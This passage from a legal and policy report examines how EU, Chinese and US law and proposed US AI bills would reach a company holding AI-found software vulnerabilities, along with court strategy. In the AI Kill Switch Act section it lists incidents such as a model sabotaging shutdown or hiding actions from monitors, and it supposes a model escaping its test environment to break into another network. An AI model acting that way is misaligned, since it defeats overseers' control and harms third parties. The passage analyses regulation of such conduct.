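Manufacturers file through a single online platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Each report goes to the agency and to a national response team, which normally forwards it to its counterparts in the countries where the product is on sale. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) says that open-source stewards (organizations that support open-source projects) must report to the extent they are involved in a product's development. Individual volunteers do not have to report.

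In October 2023, while legislators were negotiating the Act, more than 50 security experts signed an open letter against the 24-hour deadline. They argued that dozens of government agencies would have a live database of unpatched flaws, which hackers would try to steal and the agencies might use for spying. They also feared that makers would become less willing to work with researchers if a researcher's report could trigger an official filing. They proposed that makers report only after a fix was available, and that the law bar agencies from using reports for intelligence or attacks. Legislators kept the deadline and did not add that ban.

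The Act lets the response team that receives a report delay passing it to other countries on security grounds. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*, on cyberresilienceact.eu, describes an additional EU measure that sets the conditions for a delay. In exceptional cases, ENISA receives only basic details at first. Despite these protections, the site calls the resulting registry "an extraordinary target" in the wrong hands.

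That is a fair description, but a thief would get less from this registry than from a holder's files. A manufacturer doesn't have to submit a working exploit or steps to reproduce the flaw in its early reports, and every flaw on the list is already known to at least one attacker. The invented company's server has 25 exploits and 400 flaws that perhaps nobody else knows about. The experts' worry about spying is harder to answer, because the risk depends on how well each of the EU's 27 governments separates its response team from its intelligence services.

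### Which duties reach a company that finds other people's flaws

| | The product's maker | A company that finds a flaw in somebody else's product |
|---|---|---|
| China: report to the ministry in two days | Yes | No, though the maker must report once it knows |
| China: limits on publishing and on sharing abroad | Yes | Yes, if it works in China |
| EU: report exploited flaws within 24 hours | Yes, if it sells in the EU | No, but it may report voluntarily |

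A company can be in both columns. If the invented company sells its scanner in Europe and attackers exploit a flaw in it, the company must report the flaw. Article 14 covers any exploited vulnerability contained in a product, so the company must also report exploited flaws in the scanner's open-source libraries. If it notices attackers using one of its 400 unreported findings against an unrelated product, European law does not require it to tell anyone. But if it tells the maker, the maker has 24 hours to report the flaw.

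Europe's reporting duty may also help US agencies indirectly. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, in *Get Ready* (2026), expect it to increase pressure on companies to disclose the same flaws to other governments and to customers. An American software maker now has to tell European officials about an exploited flaw within a day, and refusing to tell the US federal civilian cyber agency would then look odd. But an agency hoping to keep a flaw secret would lose out, since European officials will hear about it once the maker learns that attackers are using it.

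### Four bills on AI models

The four main bills before Congress would regulate AI developers rather than copy either law, and none had become law by early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the first three in the table. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

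| Bill | Sponsors and stage | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy; discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and safety standards that models must meet |
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Trahan; revised version of a bill from July | Checks by independent organizations, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff | Approval before a developer can release an advanced model |
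| AI Kill Switch Act | Representatives Lieu and Moran; introduced on July 23 | Orders from the Department of Homeland Security to slow or shut down a model after an incident |

**The SAFE AI Act** would bring officials closest to a company's findings. Its evaluators would test models before developers deployed them, even internally. To measure how well a model hacks, they would probably run it on real software, as developers do, which would give them any flaws it found. They might also ask to see earlier results. A demand for all 1,000 records so that another agency could use them would go well beyond testing a model, and the company could resist it on that ground. The sponsors are still asking for comments, so developers could ask now for a rule requiring evaluators to report the flaws they find to the software's maker.

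The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If the company's model broke into a stranger's live server to confirm a flaw, the company might have to pay for the damage. A blocking order that stopped the company from using its model would end the search for new flaws, but the company could still report the 400 it already had.

The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "strong government oversight and due process" but does not specify who would hear an appeal. This omission matters most for emergency orders to halt a model, which the Commerce Secretary could start issuing almost immediately, while most of the other provisions would take 18 months to start.

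**The FRONTIER Act** would require reports, but mostly about models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, defines a "critical safety incident" to include unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control of the model, and actual harm from a catastrophic risk. If hackers copied the weights, the developer would have to tell the Commerce Department. Theft of the 25 exploits, which would be far easier to use, would not count as an incident unless someone caused a disaster with them.

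Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including models that only their staff use, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The July text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It lists help with a cyber weapon that is not publicly available as one way this could happen. A model that wrote a working exploit for hospital equipment might meet that definition. The company would have to report the danger, but it could probably describe what the model can do without attaching the exploit. State attorneys general who opted in would also receive the reports, which is a reason to leave out technical details. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation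 per day.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so it would not cover any danger resulting from an agency's lawful use of one of the company's exploits.

These duties would miss many holders of vulnerability knowledge because they would apply only to large developers. A large developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, had more than $50 million in revenue over three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in that time. A small security firm that uses somebody else's model to find flaws would not have to report them.

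The July text gives companies more procedural protection than export law does, because Commerce would have to consult the public before making regulations under it. Commerce could also issue emergency orders restricting training or deployment, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Unless Congress provided otherwise, a company could challenge such an order as arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, which it can't do with an export-control letter.

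**The MONITOR Act** is a licensing bill. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach, in which developers submit to a nominally voluntary review. They describe approval as a condition of release, so the bill, like the voluntary framework, would miss models that only a company's own staff use. The independent organization checking a model might see examples of flaws the model had found, but the purpose of the review would be to decide whether the public should have the model. A developer refused approval could normally sue, as applicants for other federal licenses can, but it would have to keep the model off the market during the case.

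### The shutdown bill

The AI Kill Switch Act would grant the most detailed investigative powers and provide the clearest route to a court. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) presents the bill as a way to stop systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover a company that offers a model to others, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and used computing power worth more than $100 million to develop it, so a developer that kept its model entirely in-house would be exempt.

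The Department of Homeland Security, acting through the federal civilian cyber agency, could issue an order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include a model sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. Incidents during structured testing don't count. The list doesn't include a person getting past a model's safeguards, so the bypass that led Commerce to restrict Anthropic's models in June would probably not have justified an order under this bill.

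Finding a software flaw is not an incident. But suppose the invented company is large enough to be covered, and its model, while searching a product for flaws, leaves its test environment and breaks into another company's network. The company would have 15 days to report this. The agency could order it to suspend the model, and the company would have to preserve the weights and the model's activity data, which would probably include the flaws the model had just found. Officials could then inspect the company's offices to check that it had complied, and subpoena documents and testimony.

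Officials could use those powers to obtain the findings connected to the incident. The subpoena power covers only matters under the bill, so they would struggle to justify asking for the rest of the 1,000 records. The bill protects what they collect from freedom of information requests but does not limit sharing it within the government. An intelligence agency could therefore receive an exploit that the company had surrendered to a safety investigation. Congress could close this gap by copying the limits on use in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

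A company that received an order would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The fine for defying an emergency order could reach $20 million a day, compared with a maximum of $10,000 under the Defense Production Act, so few companies would wait for a ruling before complying. The order could not be secret, because the company would have to tell its users about it and the department would have to report to Congress.

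### What could happen in the next Congress

None of the bills is likely to pass before this Congress ends in early January. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, which improves the chances of a strong AI law, though President Trump could veto it.

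Congress can ask companies about the vulnerabilities they have found without passing a new law. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) tells AI companies to expect more congressional oversight and to check how they keep documents before inquiries start. A committee can subpoena records on any subject on which Congress could legislate, including vulnerability reporting. It doesn't have to honor trade secret claims, and members who reveal a record's contents in a hearing can't be sued for it. A committee would probably settle for numbers and examples of flaws already fixed. If it demanded records of unpatched flaws, the company should offer a private briefing before handing over any files.

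## Constitutional and court limits on any order

Until Congress passes one of these bills, any legal dispute over findings will depend on older statutes and the Constitution. A company that receives an order would usually argue first that no statute authorizes it. A judge can often decide that point without weighing secret evidence, and winning on it defeats the whole order. The company would next argue that the order violates its right to free speech. Neither argument helps a company that sues in the wrong court or after the agency has copied its files.

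### Whether Congress authorized the order

In February 2026 the Supreme Court limited what a President can do under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a broadly worded emergency statute and the main sanctions law. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits, then used the Act to tax imports. The government relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are separated by 16 other words in the Act. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine justices held that a power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them.

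Three of the six justices in the majority, led by Chief Justice John Roberts, also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts look for clear authorization before concluding that Congress delegated a highly consequential power. It mattered to them that no President had used the Act for tariffs in almost 50 years, and they refused to make an exception for emergency statutes. But the other three thought the case didn't need the doctrine, and the dissenters objected to applying it to foreign affairs. Roberts also left open how it applies to foreign-affairs powers other than tariffs.

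A company resisting an order for its findings therefore can't count on a majority of justices to support the doctrine. It would also struggle to show that the stakes are high enough, because one of the earlier cases involved $430 billion in student debt, while the 1,000 records in the hypothetical case might be worth a few million dollars. The company's lawyers could answer that the size of the claimed power matters more than the size of one order, because if the word "services" lets an agency choose what one company's model searches, it also lets the agency direct every software company in the country.

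The argument from the ordinary reading of the text is safer, because six justices accepted it. They noted that when Congress delegates tariff powers, it names them and sets limits. Congress has done much the same with vulnerabilities. The 2021 subpoena power lets the federal civilian cyber agency obtain only the contact details of a vulnerable system's owner, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 mentions vulnerabilities by name and leaves sharing voluntary. An agency that reads a much broader power into the word "materials" has to explain why Congress wrote these narrower provisions. The government would reply that the Defense Production Act expressly authorizes compulsion, whereas the sanctions law does not expressly authorize taxes. That reply is weaker for a company's internal files than for services it already sells.

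### The Apple cases

The government sometimes asks a judge to compel help under the All Writs Act of 1789. The digital rights group EFF explains that the act lets a court require third parties to help carry out an order it has already made. In October 2015 the government asked a federal court in Brooklyn to make Apple bypass the lock screen on the iPhone of Jun Feng, a suspect in a methamphetamine case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc*.

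In *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc.* (2016), Magistrate Judge James Orenstein refused to compel Apple to extract data from an iPhone. The All Writs Act allows only orders "agreeable to the usages and principles of law", and he concluded that forcing Apple to work for the government against its will did not meet that standard, according to *NY Magistrate Rejects DOJ Request to Compel Apple to Extract iPhone Data* (2016), a summary by ZwillGen, a law firm that acted for Apple. Judges in these cases also apply a test from *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), based on how close the third party is to the matter, how heavy the burden on it would be, and whether the government needs its help.

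Two weeks before Orenstein ruled, a magistrate judge in California had ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of a phone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers, who had killed 14 people. Apple challenged the order. In late March the FBI dropped the case because it had bought a way into the phone from an outside party, and its director hinted that the price was more than $1 million. The Brooklyn case ended in April, when somebody supplied the passcode, so no appeals court ruled on either case.

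The Act would not help an agency get all 1,000 records, because there is no earlier court order for the company to help carry out. But if the FBI had a warrant for a spy's phone and one of the company's 25 exploits would open it, the burden on the company would be much lighter than Apple's, since the exploit already exists. Apple made the phones and controlled their software, though, while this company only knows about a flaw in someone else's product. Orenstein thought even Apple was too remote from Feng's alleged crime, and a judge who agreed with him would almost certainly think this company was too remote as well.

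### Whether the order restrains speech

US courts presume that a prior restraint is unconstitutional. The test of direct, immediate and irreparable harm comes from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in the Pentagon Papers case. Mark and Scher distinguish this classic restraint from an administrative one, in which people must get an official's permission before they speak. Courts allow some permission systems, but *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, requires officials to decide quickly, go to court themselves if they refuse, and get a prompt ruling. A Commerce Department letter like the one Anthropic received in June takes effect at once, and the company must sue to challenge it.

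In August 2008 the public agency that runs Boston's subway sued three MIT students who planned to describe weaknesses in its fare cards at the hacking conference DEF CON. A federal judge issued a temporary restraining order the day before the talk. The order did little to keep the weaknesses secret, because the organizers had already given attendees the slides, and the agency's own court filing made public the students' confidential report on the flaws. Ten days later another judge refused to extend the order. He based his decision on the computer crime law the agency had cited and did not rule on the First Amendment question.

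The three main appeals court rulings on whether computer code is speech come from disputes over encryption:

- **Bernstein.** Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a cipher called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed an export license. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that programmers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint because they lacked firm deadlines and proper court review. The ruling binds nobody, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government then relaxed the rules.
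- **Junger.** Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. Commerce let him export a printed book chapter that contained code, but not the same code in electronic form. The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. Because code also makes a computer do things, the government can regulate it under a more lenient test. This ruling still binds federal judges in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.
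- **Corley.** Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, posted a program that defeats the copy protection on DVDs, and film studios sued him under a 1998 copyright law. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order forbidding him to post it or link to it. The judges reasoned that the law was aimed at what the program did, whatever it might teach a reader.

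Snuffle, the program in *Bernstein*, was an encryption system. Mark and Scher describe it as a tool for finding security flaws, so the case is a weaker match for an AI scanner than their description suggests. *Corley* is a closer precedent for a holder of findings, because Corley's program was effectively an exploit.

### Exploits, descriptions and text written by a model

Courts would therefore probably treat the 25 exploits differently from the rest of the company's records. An order that stopped the company from posting working exploits would have a decent chance of being upheld under *Corley*, especially if it let the company send them to the maintainers who need them. An order against describing a flaw in words would target the content of the speech, so the government would have to meet a much stricter test. The technical character of a bug report shouldn't matter, since the Supreme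 Court protected even pharmacies' prescription records in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011).

The government's case would be weakest for an order forbidding private reports to maintainers, because it would have to show that telling the one person who can fix the flaw would cause direct and immediate damage. Losing access to a foreign network is a real setback for an intelligence agency, but it is hard to describe as the kind of disaster Stewart had in mind.

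AI may make it harder to distinguish an exploit from a description of a flaw. If a model can turn a detailed report into a working exploit within minutes, government lawyers can argue that the report is itself functional. A court could answer that people have always been able to follow instructions, and that the First Amendment protects written instructions even if a machine can now carry them out. No appeals court appears to have ruled on this question. A company could lower the risk by not publishing the steps to reproduce a flaw.

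Lawyers also disagree about whether the First Amendment protects text that a model wrote. Mark and Scher think it probably protects what people use a language model to write, but gives the model no rights of its own. In May 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company that ran the chatbot assert its users' right to receive the output. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a company still makes a protected choice when it leaves the choice to an AI tool.

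For the company's 1,000 findings, the uncertainty probably matters little. Its engineers have confirmed each one and decided whom to tell, so the speech is the company's, just as a letter is the speech of the person who signs it and not of the typist. The maintainers also have an interest, because the Supreme Court has recognized a right to receive information. The company's position would be weaker if the government tried to stop the release of thousands of raw reports that nobody had read, because it would be hard to say whose opinion or judgment they contained. A company that expects a dispute should have a named engineer review each report before it goes out.

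### Orders to disclose or create something

Handing over existing records rarely counts as compelled speech under the First Amendment. Businesses routinely file reports with the government, and judges mostly treat demands for records as a Fourth Amendment matter. A company cannot invoke the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination, which applies only to individuals. An individual researcher who tested a flaw on a live server without permission could sometimes refuse to produce her notes because doing so would help prove a crime.

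The compelled speech argument is stronger against a demand for new work. Apple argued in the California case that writing software under orders was compelled speech, but the case ended before a judge could decide. Rozenshtein raises a similar argument that, if a developer's training choices are editorial, an order to retrain a model without its safeguards would make the company express values it rejects, though he considers the law unsettled. A demand that a company's engineers write an exploit for a hospital system resembles Apple's situation, while a demand to run an existing scanner looks more like ordinary commerce.

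### Getting the case before the right judge

Maintainers would struggle to sue over a secret order, as they would over informal pressure. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists could not challenge a surveillance law because they could not show that the government had intercepted or was about to intercept their communications.

A company that sues in the wrong court can win and still have its case dismissed. Two small businesses won their tariff case before a district judge in Washington, but the Supreme Court ordered the judge to dismiss it because only the Court of International Trade could hear the claim. The Supreme Court could still rule because five other businesses and 12 states had sued in the Court of International Trade. Anthropic had to challenge its two supply-chain designations in different courts and filed both suits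 on March 9. It had only 60 days to file the one in the D.C. Circuit.

Anthropic needed both suits because Judge Lin's March injunction may not have covered the second designation. Charlie Bullock told Breaking Defense (2026) that some lawyers read her order that way, which would leave Anthropic about where it was the day before the injunction, but that a court could read it more broadly. A company whose order cites more than one statute should check the review provisions of each, and file in both places if it is unsure.

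Most companies would sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge cancel a decision that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's authority. A judge normally considers the reasons the agency had when it acted, which can greatly help a company. The Northern District of California found that the Pentagon's memorandum on Anthropic came after two of the three actions it was meant to justify, and the government conceded procedural errors.

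The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't apply to the President, to military authority exercised in the field in wartime, or to decisions that a statute leaves entirely to an agency. The Defense Production Act exempts its regulations from the normal rulemaking procedures but not from court review, so a rated order is easier to challenge than an export-control letter, which is exempt from both.

### Deference, secret evidence and the state secrets privilege

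Judges tend to accept officials' predictions about national security, but they can still examine whether officials acted as if they believed them. Lin did this when she pointed to the Pentagon's continued talks with Anthropic. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) quotes this line from her ruling: "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check".

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential. When it declined to suspend the other designation, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital technology during a war. The company in the hypothetical case could point to harm that money would not repair, because an agency would still know how an exploit worked after returning it, and users of the flawed software could suffer. The government would answer that judges should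 not decide what its hackers may use.

Unlike Lin, the D.C. Circuit did not think Anthropic needed a hearing beforehand. It accepted prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards, because the statute allows delay for urgent national security reasons. A hearing after the agency has copied everything is nearly useless to a holder of findings. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

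If an agency will not discuss its reasons in open court, judges can read classified evidence privately, as they do in cases about national security letters. The government can also withhold evidence altogether under the state secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court recognized in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three widows suing over a military plane crash had sought the accident report, and the Court let the Air Force withhold it. The report became public about half a century later. It described poor maintenance and contained little that looked secret.

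A successful claim of the state secrets privilege removes the evidence from the case and sometimes ends the case. The privilege would hurt the company less than it hurt the widows in United States v. Reynolds, because the company already has the findings. The government would mostly be withholding its reasons for wanting them, and a judge can decide whether a bug report is a "material" without knowing those reasons. The government would be in a harder position in a criminal trial for refusing an order, because it may have to drop the charges if it can't give the defendant enough of the classified evidence for a fair trial.

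### The first two weeks after an order

Suppose the order arrives on a Friday evening, as the Commerce letter to Anthropic did, and that the company thinks it unlawful.

| Response | What the company risks | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|
| Comply under protest and sue | The agency keeps whatever it learns, even if the company wins | Compliance at once, a final ruling in five to seven months or more |
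| Refuse in writing | Prosecution, with up to one year in prison under the Defense Production Act and 20 under export law | The government chooses when to go to court |
| Seek a temporary restraining order | The original penalties, if the company disobeys before a judge acts | A decision often within days, lasting up to 14 days and renewable once |

That evening, the company's lawyers should find out which statute the order cites, who signed it, when it takes effect, and whether it forbids disclosure. They should stop any routine deletion of the files, because destroying them now could be obstruction. If the order demands only a copy, the company can keep reporting flaws to maintainers and has good reason to report the remaining 400 quickly. If the order forbids disclosure, the company should stop reporting and ask in writing for permission to tell maintainers about the most dangerous flaws.

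Over the weekend, the company's lawyers would ask the agency not to enforce the order until a judge has reviewed it. Government lawyers sometimes agree, because a judge who has a few days to think is less likely to rule hastily against the government. If they refuse, the company should file its challenge on Monday or Tuesday, under seal if the order is secret, and ask for a restraining order the same day. Rozenshtein notes that courts can sometimes grant one within days.

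It makes sense for the company to comply with an order to lock out the 30 foreign engineers, because the penalty for defiance is severe and it can let them back in if it wins. But it doesn't make sense to hand over the 25 exploits under protest, because no judge can reverse the disclosure. The company could instead offer to lodge them with the court under seal, which would keep them from the agency while showing that the company isn't hiding them. If the demand is for new work, the company can usually refuse in writing at first, and the time allowed for rejecting an ordinary rated order is longer than the two weeks.

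By the end of the second week, the company might have a restraining order but probably nothing more lasting. Anthropic sued ten days after the Pentagon announced its measures and five days after the formal letter. Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction 17 days later, then delayed it for a week. The D.C. Circuit took four weeks to refuse an emergency stay. The final rulings came 171 and 200 days after Anthropic sued. Legion LegalTech sued over the June export order 11 days after Commerce issued it, and Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

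If the company loses its request for a restraining order, it should reconsider refusing, because the government may then ask the judge to order compliance. A company that defies an agency's order can argue at trial that the order was unlawful, but it generally can't use that defense if it defies a judge's order. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld the contempt convictions of civil rights marchers who had disobeyed an injunction that was probably unconstitutional. If the judge ordered compliance, the company would have to comply or get a higher court to suspend the order, which might take only hours or might take longer than the deadline allows.

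### Congress, inspectors general, publicity and allies

Members of Congress can question officials, hold up budgets and demand documents much faster than a court can reach a final ruling. The four House members who questioned the Commerce Secretary in June wrote within six days, but only because Anthropic had announced the letter. When an order is classified, officials may brief a few members of the intelligence committees, who can't discuss it with their constituents or with outside experts. The law on national security letters doesn't list members of Congress among the people a recipient may tell. An ordinary rated order doesn't restrict whom a company can tell, so the company can call its representative the same day. Ending a declared emergency is harder because, as Roberts pointed out in the tariff case, it takes a veto-proof majority.

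Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, can read secret files and investigate without a complaint from the company. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI had misused national security letters and undercounted them in its reports to Congress. Congress had ordered the investigation, which came years after many of the letters were sent. Inspectors general can't cancel an order, and the heads of some departments, including Defense, can stop an inquiry on national security grounds if they tell Congress. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials who sued.

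Publicity has probably had more effect than either, as it did for the two inventors whose secrecy orders the government dropped in 1978. The June order was hard to hide because it took two models away from customers. Bloomberg published the letter, which the Harvard Law Review calls secret, four days after it arrived. An order to hand over findings and keep quiet would be easier to hide because it would not interrupt anyone's service. A public ledger like Anthropic's could still help outsiders notice one. If a company that normally reports findings within weeks left hundreds of dated entries unreported for months, outsiders might ask why, but they would be guessing, since the company might just be short of staff.

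Allied governments can put pressure on Washington that a company can't, and their hospitals and ministries often run the same flawed software. The United States put this kind of pressure on Britain in 2025. In January, Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to its customers' encrypted backups. The Washington Post revealed the order in February, which allowed American officials to object publicly. In August the US director of national intelligence said Britain had agreed to drop the order, though press reports in October described a new one limited to British users. An ally can't protest an American order it doesn't know about, and an ally that does know might have learned of it because its own intelligence agency was sharing in the results.
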